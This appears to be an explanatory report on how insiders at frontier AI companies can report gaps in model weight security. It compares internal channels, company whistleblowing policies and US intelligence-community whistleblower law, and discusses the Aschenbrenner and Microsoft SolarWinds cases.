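# Reporting weaknesses in model weight security without creating a leak

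## Why a report about model weight security is itself sensitive

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer uses thousands of specialised chips to process enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting the numbers until the model can write, program or reason. The weights are stored in a very large set of files, and anyone who copies those files has the model. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their time, therefore guard their weights, but people who work there sometimes discover that the security is poor. An insider (a current or former employee or contractor who knows of the problem through their work) has to decide whom to tell and how much to say, because a report with enough detail to get a security gap fixed may also help a thief exploit it.

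### What there is to steal

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, bases much of its case for guarding weights on cost. The computing power, data and research that make a model expensive all go into producing its weights. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Running a finished model of that generation cost about half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

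Customers normally use a model over the internet, through a service that lets the company watch for abuse and cut people off. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, first author of the RAND study, says that the company's monitoring no longer matters at that point, and that a thief can remove the model's built-in refusals with a little further training.

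Nobody can undo a theft of model weights, because the thief takes a copy. The company still has its own files and may not notice the theft. It can change a stolen password, but it can't change or recall weights on someone else's machine. Building a newer model doesn't necessarily make the stolen one harmless either. Nevo granted that a rival state's advantage from a theft would fade as better models appeared, though he thought it might last years. He worried more that someone would use the model to do something terrible, and the stolen model would be just as useful for that after the company had built a better one.

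Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished research and training methods that would let a rival build a comparable model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) counts research and software of this sort among the assets a developer must protect. In one respect they are harder to guard than weights. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so a copy being taken out is large enough to notice. But RAND pointed out that an engineer can carry an architecture out in their head, and many more staff need to know it. A complaint about poorly guarded research can contain the research itself, while a complaint about poorly guarded weights can at worst describe how to reach them.

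Reports about weight security need care even if rivals can already copy American models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In September 2026, US agencies accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). But distillation produces only an imitation, and it works only on models that a company lets outsiders use. Outsiders can get the models a company keeps for internal use only by stealing them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from mid-2026, argues that these are probably the most dangerous models, some of them without safety guardrails and some trained on purpose to misbehave for research.

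### How well the companies guard it

RAND sorts protection into five security levels and defines each by the attacker it should stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, including many hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee |
| 4 | Leading state-grade hacking organisations in most of their standard operations |
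| 5 | The very best of those organisations, in most of their top-priority operations |

The levels draw on interviews with 32 experts, and RAND offered them as benchmarks, not as a certification standard. The top level was aspirational in 2024. RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and deploy.

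It also catalogued 38 routes to the weights in nine categories. Four cover common kinds of computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, undermining access controls, and bypassing them. The other five are weaknesses specific to AI systems, unusual ways into isolated networks, physical entry, suppliers, and people, whom an attacker may bribe, threaten or plant. Attackers have used the vast majority of these routes in the real world. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so neglecting one can waste much of the money spent on the others.

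The newest public assessment of the leading companies appeared on 4 December 2026, when the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below level 3. The difference matters because level 3 is the first level where the attackers include insiders and organised criminals. All three articles retell the Financial Times story, so they do not corroborate each other. Some months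 earlier, *Closing the AI Security Gap* had already placed the frontier companies broadly at level 3, with a few of Anthropic's controls closer to level 4.

Outsiders have little means of checking how well a company protects its model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024 about keeping their promises to the US government. The average score on model weight security was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. These scores measure disclosure, so a company might guard its weights well but score poorly because it says nothing, perhaps for good security reasons. Some of the 11 also hardly develop models at all. Still, for most of these companies, only current and former employees know how secure the weights are.

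In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of frontier model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light in 2026. Weights have leaked in other ways, however. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press accounts about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta's model appeared online while the company was giving it to approved researchers, which is different from a break-in.

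Some incidents have come closer to weight theft. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company began its limited release. Reaching a model is not the same as copying its weights, but it is still a concern.

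The absence of publicly known thefts of model weights is weak evidence of safety, because a competent thief would leave no public trace. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### The reporter's dilemma

If an insider finds a gap in the security around model weights and says nothing, the gap stays open, and others may already have found it. But a careless report reveals details, such as where the gap is or how to exploit it, that an attacker would otherwise have to search for. Such a report is more dangerous when the insider understands the problem well.

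One of the 38 attack routes in the RAND catalogue is exploiting flaws that have been reported but not fully repaired. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo said that a capable attacker can also break into the channels people use to report flaws, and so receive a steady supply of new flaws to exploit.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours by mid-2026, and links the drop to AI tools that write exploits automatically. These figures cover software in general, not AI companies in particular. If they are even roughly right, attackers can exploit a partly described weakness almost at once, and an insider who waits a few months for a manager to respond takes a larger risk than they would have a few years ago.

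To the company, an insider who could report a weakness is also a suspect. Nevo gives the example of a chief executive who grants 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98% sure that each one would never steal them. If their loyalties are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or about 36%, which leaves a nearly two-in-three chance of at least one thief. The 98% is illustrative, but the reasoning explains why RAND urges companies to give fewer people access and to run programmes that look for insider threats. These measures are sensible, but they make reporting harder, because fewer people are in a position to notice a gap, an anonymous complaint is easier to trace, and an employee who gathers documents about weak points looks much like one planning a theft.

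### Leaks, whistleblowing and vulnerability reports

People use the word "leak" loosely, and the same facts can appear in a leak or in another kind of disclosure. Here, a leak means a disclosure to someone with no authority to receive it, often a journalist or the whole internet. The leaker alone decides what to reveal, and no recipient has a duty to keep it secret.

A whistleblower's report goes from an insider to someone with the power to act, and it usually carries an accusation: the company is breaking the law, misleading its customers or running a danger it will not admit to. When the recipient and the subject are both on a list that the law sets out, the report is a protected disclosure and the employer may not retaliate. (The legal term "AI security vulnerability" covers roughly the ground of the plain phrase "security gap".)

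A vulnerability report is a technical notice, not an accusation. It goes to whoever can repair the flaw and commonly comes from a stranger. Many software companies invite such reports and pay for them. Rao (2026) recounts in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that in September 2026 outside researchers in a bug-hunting programme used Anthropic's model Claude to get into OpenAI's systems. Researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means that the finder tells the maker first and publishes only after a repair or a deadline. RAND includes bug-hunting programmes in its benchmark for level 2 and a scheme for reporting security risks in its benchmark for level 3. A company with no working way to hear about its own security gaps therefore falls short of the level that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or near, according to the December accounts.

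An insider's complaint about weight security tends to be a whistleblower's report that contains a vulnerability report. The accusation may need a wide audience, but very few people should see the technical part.

### Trade secrets and classified information

Most of what an insider at an AI company knows is a trade secret, which belongs to the company and is not classified information. American law defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because others do not have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. Companies defend trade secrets with contracts and lawsuits, and prosecutors can charge people who steal them.

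A company cannot classify its own model weights, however dangerous they would be in the wrong hands. The government can classify only information that it owns or controls, and an authorised official must first judge that disclosing it would damage national security. The official then marks it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how severe the damage would be.

To see classified information, a person must have both a clearance and a need to know. A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust the person with material up to a certain level. A need to know means that the person's official work requires that particular item. People may read and discuss the most sensitive intelligence only in a SCIF, a secure room that the government has accredited against eavesdropping and that visitors enter without their phones.

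AI companies and the US government are moving closer together on security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes AI companies recruiting from the intelligence agencies. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for the government to share classified threat intelligence with the companies and to adapt personnel vetting to their staff. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should stop treating the companies' security as a private business decision.

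An insider who has learned from a government briefing which foreign service is trying to get the weights holds classified information, and a complaint that repeats it is classified too. If the insider has only noticed that the company ignores its own access rules, that knowledge is a trade secret at most, though it may be just as useful to a foreign service. An insider in this position quite possibly has no clearance, no secure room to talk in and no official whose job is to hear the complaint.

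An author can split a document that has to serve both a wide audience and a narrow one. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) did so in November with a joint report on Chinese AI models, which has public findings and a classified annex. An insider can split a complaint the same way, into a summary that is safe to circulate and a restricted annex for the exploitable detail.

There are three main views on who should receive such a report. Some would keep it inside the company, where the people who can fix the weakness work and the fewest others will learn of it. Others would send it to a government recipient able to keep secrets, either an inspector general (a watchdog inside a federal agency) or the intelligence committees of Congress. Still others would warn the public without giving details, on the theory that a company can ignore a private complaint more easily than a public embarrassment.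 Supporters of these views disagree about whether a company will act on bad news about itself without outside scrutiny, and whether officials can understand a technical weakness, keep it secret and pass the complaint on in time. They also disagree about how much detail a recipient needs in order to act, whether even a vague warning attracts thieves, and which of these routes the law protects.

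## The case for reporting only inside the company

An insider who finds a gap in model weight security usually needs only minutes to reach colleagues who can close it because they control the accounts, networks and permissions involved. An inspector general, a senator or a newspaper can't change settings on a private company's machines. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that attackers now need only about ten hours to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. If so, hardly anyone outside the company could act in time.

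An internal report also reaches the fewest people. Nevo's arithmetic about employees with access to the weights also applies to people who read about a gap. If each new reader independently has a 98% chance of keeping the details secret, sending the report to ten more people leaves an 82% chance that none of them leaks it. Outside readers also have their own phones, assistants and email systems, which the company can't secure. The company's security staff already know most of what the report contains.

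An insider who reports a weakness to a colleague whose job covers it doesn't break a confidentiality agreement or give away a trade secret, whereas telling an outsider may do both unless a law protects the disclosure. The insider can also tell the colleague everything, without splitting the report into a summary and an annex. Full detail makes the report more likely to succeed, because a vague complaint is hard to act on. It also helps when the insider is wrong, because a colleague who knows of another safeguard that covers the apparent gap can settle the matter in one conversation.

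A company has better reasons to act on a complaint about weight security than on most complaints. Cheating customers is profitable until someone exposes it, but a company whose weights are stolen is itself the first victim. Still, its interests only partly match the public's. If a thief uses the model to attack someone, people outside the company suffer most of the harm, while the company pays for the security measures and its researchers put up with the inconvenience.

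Finally, a working internal channel may prevent leaks. James Ball, who covered Edward Snowden's disclosures for the Guardian, writes in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that whistleblowers usually go to the press as a last resort, and that almost all of those he has worked with had already tried an official channel without success. When current and former AI company staff called in June 2024 for a right to warn the public, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous hotline and a safety committee that includes board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

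All these arguments assume that the company will act on what it hears.

### Coordinated disclosure and its deadline

Software security has an established way of dealing with makers who ignore private reports, called coordinated disclosure. The finder writes privately to the maker, with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The maker acknowledges the report, checks it and starts work on a fix. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, normally gives makers 90 days from the report to release the fix, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University gives 45. If the deadline passes without a fix, the finder publishes the details. If the maker releases a fix in time, the finder publishes afterwards, and Project Zero usually waits another 30 days so that users can install the update.

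Publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, but it also helps the people who run the software, who can switch off the affected feature, watch for intruders or change supplier. Without a deadline for publication, they might keep using a flawed product for years while someone else secretly found the same flaw. The threat of publication also pushes the maker to fix the flaw by a set date.

Little of this applies to the systems where an AI company keeps its weights. The company is the only user, and it already knows about the weakness. Nobody outside can install a fix or switch anything off, so publishing the details would inform attackers without protecting anyone. Some repairs would also take longer than any normal deadline allows. RAND thought in 2024 that the measures needed for its top security level might take about five years. An insider is also poorly placed to threaten publication,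 because employees have signed a contract that binds them to secrecy, while independent researchers generally have no such duty to the maker.

The private report, the acknowledgement and the fix still make sense inside a company. The deadline can work too, if missing it sends the complaint to someone more senior instead of to the public. In *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, one company, apparently Google DeepMind, promised to acknowledge a report within 7 days, give an update within 30 and an outcome within 90. If it missed those dates, the person who made the report could go to the company's leadership or to a regulator. OpenAI answered that it had no timelines, though it has since introduced some.

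### What the companies' policies provide

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all accept anonymous reports, but they differ in how far they pass a report on and which subjects they accept.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | General policy, revised January 2026 | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | None of its own found; Google's Code of Conduct applies |
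| Who receives a report | Manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or a hotline | The officer in charge of the framework, or an executive who does not report to that officer | Manager, Employee Relations, Ethics & Compliance or a helpline |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes | Yes, but the reporter must check back for questions |
| Route to the board | Compliance or investigators decide | Quarterly updates on all reports; prompt notice of serious, substantiated ones | Staff can write to the Audit Committee about misconduct by top executives |
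| Security gaps | Names breaches of security policy, not weak security as such | Covered if the gap breaches the framework | Covered if the gap breaches the Code or another Google policy |

OpenAI (2026) promises in its *Raising Concerns Policy* to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally to give an update within 30 days. Its examples of misconduct include violations a colleague might commit, such as bypassing access controls and mishandling restricted data. An insider is just as likely to find that everyone follows the rules but the rules are too weak. The policy does not list that problem, although the company welcomes reports on unlisted subjects.

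Such an insider could instead raise an "AI safety concern", a category that covers any risk of harm from OpenAI's models. The Compliance team reviews these concerns with experts and may take them to senior leadership or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. But the review is meant to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI does not treat it as a formal investigation. If executives have knowingly accepted a weakness to keep research moving, Compliance could find that the process worked and close the matter.

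Anthropic gives its directors more regular information. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a framework for catastrophic risks, the board gets a quarterly update on every report of possible noncompliance, whether or not the company found it justified. A report about the officer who runs the framework must go to at least one board member. These rules, from the version that took effect in July, cover only breaches of the framework.

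That limit matters for weight security because an employee could find a gap that a foreign intelligence service would want to exploit, and Anthropic might still be in full compliance. In May 2025 the company removed sophisticated insiders, and insiders working under a state's control, from the threats that its current security standard must stop. It argued that a few employees stealing a model would have little effect on the dangers the standard addresses. Its more ambitious security plans are public goals, which it explicitly distinguishes from hard commitments.

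Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency alert system that staff can use for harmful uses of the company's services and a general forum where they can suggest safety improvements. The forum is a poor place for exploitable detail if many colleagues can read it.

Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own in late 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Its staff use the channels of its parent company, Alphabet, whose helpline is open to contractors and interns as well as employees. Google also lets staff write to the Audit Committee, anonymously if they wish, but only about misconduct by the chief executive, the chief executive's direct reports and senior vice presidents. A technical weakness that is no particular person's fault does not obviously qualify.

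The companies have been rated higher than these texts would suggest. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta full marks for protecting staff who report poor risk management, which includes poor cybersecurity. The institute also relies on what companies tell it privately, so the internal rules may well be broader than the public ones. An employee deciding whether to report should read the internal rules.

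### The campaign for publication

Outsiders can judge these channels only if companies publish their rules. In July 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, began a campaign for publication with more than 35 signatories. Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), the German organisation that hosts AIWI, called publication a first step and evidence of how well the policies work the second. At the time, OpenAI was the only frontier company that had published its rules, which it did in October 2024 after a row over agreements that restricted what departing staff could say.

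Anthropic followed in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) welcomed the move and noted that Anthropic was the first to publish without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. The title calls the policy partial because other Anthropic policies, not public at the time, covered ordinary misconduct and breaches of the law. A month later, AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as companies that had not published their policies.

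AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that an AI company had served his organisation with a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, although AIWI had offered to help it. He would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it. His account is the only public evidence of the letter. If his account is accurate, at least one company threatened legal action against people asking how its staff can complain, and employees there might reasonably wonder how it would treat a complaint from them.

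Publication has had some practical effect. AIWI sent OpenAI 13 recommendations after reviewing its original three-page policy. AIWI judged in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the 13-page replacement had significantly or partially addressed eight of them, though OpenAI told AIWI that a revision was already under way. The new version gives Compliance a larger role, which matters because the Legal department, which used to be at the centre of the process, has a duty to protect the company. AIWI still found no right of appeal and no direct path to the board's safety committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome.

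*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends an internal channel that is independent of both executives and lawyers, preferably with the board in charge, and that gives the reporter monthly updates. Neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's framework promises all of this. Koch is not a neutral judge, but security complaints often criticise executives' decisions, so it is reasonable to ask for a channel independent of them.

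### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on the control of AI systems more capable than people. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written an internal memo arguing that the company's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. By his account, he showed it to colleagues and a few leaders, who mostly called it helpful. Some weeks later, after what he described as a major security incident, he sent it to two or so board members.

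According to Aschenbrenner, executives were unhappy that he had gone to the board, and human resources gave him a formal warning. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He said the company told him the memo was a major reason it was firing him rather than warning him again.

The company's stated reason was that Aschenbrenner had leaked a different document. He had sent three outside researchers a paper about the safety and security preparations that advanced AI would require. He said he had removed anything sensitive, and that colleagues often sought outside comments this way. He also said that when he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

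OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that it appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they had not led to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the 2023 break-in to its messaging system, and told the board about it, before he joined. Aschenbrenner said the incident he described happened after his memo, so the two sides may be talking about different events.

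Outsiders have not seen the memo, the warning or the paper, so they cannot tell which account is right. In both, he raised security concerns inside the company. By his account, he did almost exactly what supporters of internal reporting recommend and was fired for taking his complaint above the executives. The company says it fired him for sharing a different document outside, which supporters of internal reporting would also oppose. The case also shows how easily an employer can answer a security complaint with a security accusation. The Future of Life Institute notes that Google has also often described dismissals of employees who raised ethical or scientific objections as security or academic disputes.

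OpenAI's rules are clearer now. They forbid retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith and list unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. They do not list individual board members among the people who can receive a report, so an employee who did today what Aschenbrenner says he did would still be bypassing the official channels.

### Andrew Harris's warnings at Microsoft

In 2016 Andrew Harris, who worked on security for Microsoft, found a weakness in a product that lets an organisation's staff log in once and then use many programs. An intruder who had already broken into the organisation's network could pose as a legitimate user and read its files in the cloud, leaving little trace. Renee Dudley of ProPublica reported in June 2024 that Harris complained Microsoft had not acted on his warnings. Nobody at the company appears to have punished him for giving them.

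Harris reported the flaw to the Microsoft team that handles security flaws. The team decided that it did not meet their standard for a fix because an attacker would first need access to the network. He then went to the product's managers. By his account, they agreed that the problem was serious but rejected his stopgap of advising customers to turn off a convenient feature. He recalled one product leader saying that admitting the flaw could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning government cloud business.

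In 2017 the security firm CyberArk independently described the same kind of attack in public, so keeping the weakness quiet no longer protected anyone. Harris kept pressing colleagues and warned some customers directly. He left in August 2020. That December, investigators discovered that Russian state hackers had got into many organisations through tampered updates from the software company SolarWinds. According to ProPublica, the hackers then used the weakness Harris had reported to take data from several federal agencies, including the one that maintains the American nuclear stockpile.

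Microsoft replied to ProPublica that its security team takes every report seriously, and that its assessment of this one "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus." In 2021 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had told Congress that the SolarWinds hackers exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product or service. The disagreement is partly about the word "vulnerability," which Microsoft did not apply to a weakness that an attacker could use only after breaking in by other means.

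The account of the managers' motives depends heavily on Harris, but the sequence of events is damaging even without it. A qualified employee took a detailed warning to the right people several times over about four years, and the company decided a fix wasn't worth the cost.

An AI company might do better, because the weights belong to it, whereas most of the data at risk in the Microsoft case belonged to customers. But if the company ignores a warning about its weights, the people a stolen model might harm can't protect themselves the way Microsoft's customers could have if someone had told them.

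### How often internal reports go wrong

Two cases can't show how often internal reporting fails, and the available figures don't establish this either. AIWI's *INSIDE AI #16* reports that about 75% of the people who received whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2021 had first raised their concerns internally. It also reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first.

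The second figure is less alarming than it sounds, because if most people start with their employer, most victims of retaliation will have done so too. The first figure covers only people who won an award, all of whom ended up at the SEC. It leaves out people whose employer listened and fixed the problem, and those cases matter most to the argument for internal reporting. Both figures also come from finance, where the law protects reports to a regulator more firmly than reports to a manager.

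### Insider-risk programmes

An insider-risk programme is meant to stop employees and contractors from stealing secrets, whether for money, out of resentment or under pressure from a foreign state. The company limits who can reach sensitive material, records what they do with it and investigates unusual behaviour. The leading AI companies have tightened their programmes since 2025.

Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls in May 2025, including a requirement that two people approve access to model weights. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted which staff could see or discuss sensitive projects, put fingerprint checks on some rooms and moved some of its technology onto computers with no internet connection. Anthropic now plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour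 by human and AI insiders. It calls this state "eyes on everything".

The companies have reason to be cautious. In October 2026, TechSpot reported that police had arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October who was accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

These programmes should make theft harder, and some should also reveal gaps without anyone having to complain. But they make reporting riskier, since an employee who gathers proof of a weak control can look like a thief. OpenAI lists taking documents out of its systems as theft, unless the law protects it, and the unauthorised use of alternative communication channels as a security violation. Both rules are sensible, but an employee who moves a sensitive conversation to a private app, believing the company's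 own system to be compromised, breaks the second before making any report.

Restricting information makes it harder to get a second opinion. Someone who isn't sure whether a gap is real would naturally ask a colleague, but the colleague may not have permission to know about that system.

The employee also has a lot of money at stake. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. An employee who is dismissed may lose some of that equity, which is worth roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year. Foreign staff who are dismissed can also lose the right to stay in the United States.

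A company could remove some of these drawbacks without weakening its defences. If it already keeps detailed logs, an employee need only say which control looks weak, and an investigator with the proper access can collect the proof. The company can also keep reporters' names away from the team that hunts for leakers. OpenAI partly does this, since Compliance runs the anonymous line and the company says it cannot see identifying data about anonymous users. But the people who investigate misconduct reports may come from the security department, which could itself be at fault if the complaint is about weak security. OpenAI says it checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a case.

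## The case for reporting to an inspector general or an intelligence committee

A complaint about weak security may criticise the security department or the executives, and hardly anyone inside the company is independent of both. Supporters of government reporting would therefore send the complaint to an official outside the company who routinely handles secrets.

The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community best fits that description. This official oversees programmes under the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the 18 American intelligence agencies. The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee the same agencies.

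AI executives can't fire an inspector general or anyone on an intelligence committee, or cancel their equity. The President appoints the inspector general with the Senate's approval, and only the President can remove them, after giving the intelligence committees 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. If Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of OpenAI is right, he lost his job for bypassing the executives and sending a memo to the board. An official outside the company could have read the same memo without having to work with the executives afterwards.

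The insider can also hand over the restricted annex along with the summary. The inspector general's staff hold clearances and routinely work with classified material, so the insider can safely include enough detail for them to act on the report.

Government recipients may also know things that the company doesn't. An intelligence agency might already have evidence that a foreign service is trying to reach the system the insider is worried about. Someone who can read the complaint alongside that evidence can judge its urgency better than a company security team working from its own logs.

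Finally, officials are supposed to protect the outsiders a thief could harm with a stolen model, while executives are paid to run a business.

### What an inspector general can demand

PolicyRisk's *§3033 Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, a copy of the governing statute as of April 2026, sets out the inspector general's strong formal powers inside the intelligence agencies. Agencies must provide access to their records, employees and contractors, and they can't withhold a document simply because it is highly classified. Someone who won't cooperate can lose their job or contract. The inspector general can take sworn statements and subpoena documents and other information from private companies, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. The statute doesn't let the inspector general summon an unwilling witness, but a congressional committee can, including a company's chief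 executive or the head of an intelligence agency.

The inspector general can issue subpoenas only to oversee programmes under the Director, and an AI company's training computers are not such a programme. The Director can also stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must then explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days.

The powers are weaker in practice. According to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026), from October 2025 to March 2026 the office issued no subpoenas of its own and met "substantive delays" in getting information from the agencies. It has no direct technical access to most of their records, so it often has to request them through the units it is investigating.

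Inspector General Christopher Fox wants Congress to give his investigators law enforcement powers, including the power to execute warrants and make arrests. The House intelligence committee included this in its annual bill, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). Fox argued that these powers would help his office preserve evidence and protect whistleblowers. His request implies that the office can't always get answers now.

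### The 1998 Act and its timetable

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave intelligence staff a lawful way to take classified complaints to Congress. Congress and the executive branch had disagreed about whether an employee needed permission to tell the intelligence committees about classified wrongdoing. Under the Act's compromise, the employee goes to an inspector general first. The agency head can review and comment on the complaint but must forward it to the committees if the inspector general finds it credible.

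Congress applied the same procedure to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community when it created that office in 2010. The CIA has its own version. Under another version in the U.S. Code, staff of four defence intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), can report to the Pentagon's inspector general.

The complaint should be in writing. If the employee can't write it down, the inspector general's office must record what the employee says and treat that record as a written complaint. The deadlines then run as follows, in calendar days.

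| Day | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 0 | The employee confirms to the inspector general that they intend to report to Congress |
| 14 | The inspector general must have decided whether the complaint appears credible; the decision and the complaint then go to the Director |
| 21 | The Director must have forwarded a credible complaint to the intelligence committees, with any comments |

The last date assumes that the inspector general takes all 14 days and then immediately sends the complaint to the Director. A quicker decision makes that date earlier, because the Director's seven days start when the complaint arrives. The inspector general also has to tell the employee about each step within three days, so an employee who has heard nothing by day 17 has reason to ask.

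In December 2024, Congress changed when the 14-day period begins. It used to begin when the inspector general received the complaint, but now begins only when the employee confirms the plan to go to Congress. This gives employees time to get advice before starting a formal process. However, if an employee files a complaint and waits, unaware of the need to confirm, the 14-day period doesn't start. The amendments also opened this route to former employees, if the complaint concerns their time in the job.

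The inspector general also has a way to reach Congress that does not depend on the complainant's plans. If the inspector general discovers a particularly serious or flagrant problem in a programme under the Director, they must report it to the Director immediately, and the Director must send the report to the committees within seven days.

Three weeks is fast for a government process, but attackers may now need only a few hours to exploit a new flaw. The deadlines also cover only the delivery of the complaint, not the repair. If an engineer could fix the weakness the same day, the insider would do better to tell the engineer. The official route makes more sense when the company has known about a problem for months and refuses to spend the money to fix it, as Andrew Harris says happened at Microsoft. An insider can also do both, since the statute does not prohibit raising the problem inside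 the company.

### What counts as an urgent concern

The timetable applies only to an "urgent concern", which the law defines in three ways:

- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, breach of law or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of a federal intelligence activity, if it is a matter of national security and not a difference of opinion about public policy;
- a false statement to Congress, or the deliberate withholding of information from Congress, about an important fact relating to an intelligence activity;
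- retaliation, or a threat of it, against an employee for reporting an urgent concern.

Until December 2022, a complaint under the first heading had to involve classified information. Congress then replaced that condition with the national security test, so a weakness that is a trade secret but not classified can now qualify. This matters for AI companies because most of what their staff know is not classified. But the weakness must still affect a federal intelligence activity, and poor protection of a company's own model weights usually doesn't, even if a foreign intelligence service wants the weights.

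An official could also dismiss a complaint as a "difference of opinion" about policy rather than a "deficiency." That could be reasonable if an insider believes a company should spend far more on protecting its weights, while its executives believe the present risk is acceptable. A complaint that the company has broken a specific security term in its contract with an intelligence agency would be much harder to dismiss.

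Within the executive branch, only an inspector general can decide whether a complaint meets the definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* traces this rule to the intelligence authorisation act for 2022. Congress passed the act after a 2019 dispute in which the acting Director held back a complaint that the inspector general had found urgent. The change took the decision away from the official whom the complaint might embarrass, but no court can review the inspector general's decision, even if it is wrong.

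The statute lets an employee go to the intelligence committees directly if the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible. In its flowchart of the process, however, the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community decides whether the complaint is an urgent concern before it assesses credibility. If the complaint isn't an urgent concern, the process ends there, although the office may still look into the matter in other ways. On this reading, an employee can still take an urgent concern to Congress through this route if the inspector general doesn't believe it, but can't use the route for a credible complaint that falls outside the definition.

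### Security guidance as a legal duty

If the inspector general doesn't find an employee's complaint credible, the employee can still take it to one or both intelligence committees. The employee must first give the Director, through the inspector general, a statement of the complaint and notice of the plan to contact the committees. The employee must then get the Director's instructions, also through the inspector general, on how to contact the committees without exposing secrets, and follow them.

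The guidance is a sensible precaution, because someone who phones a committee office or sends an ordinary email could expose the exploitable detail before the complaint reaches anyone with a clearance. But the employee may contact the committees only after getting the guidance. Current law sets no deadline for the Director to provide it, so a Director who does nothing can hold up a complaint the law allows.

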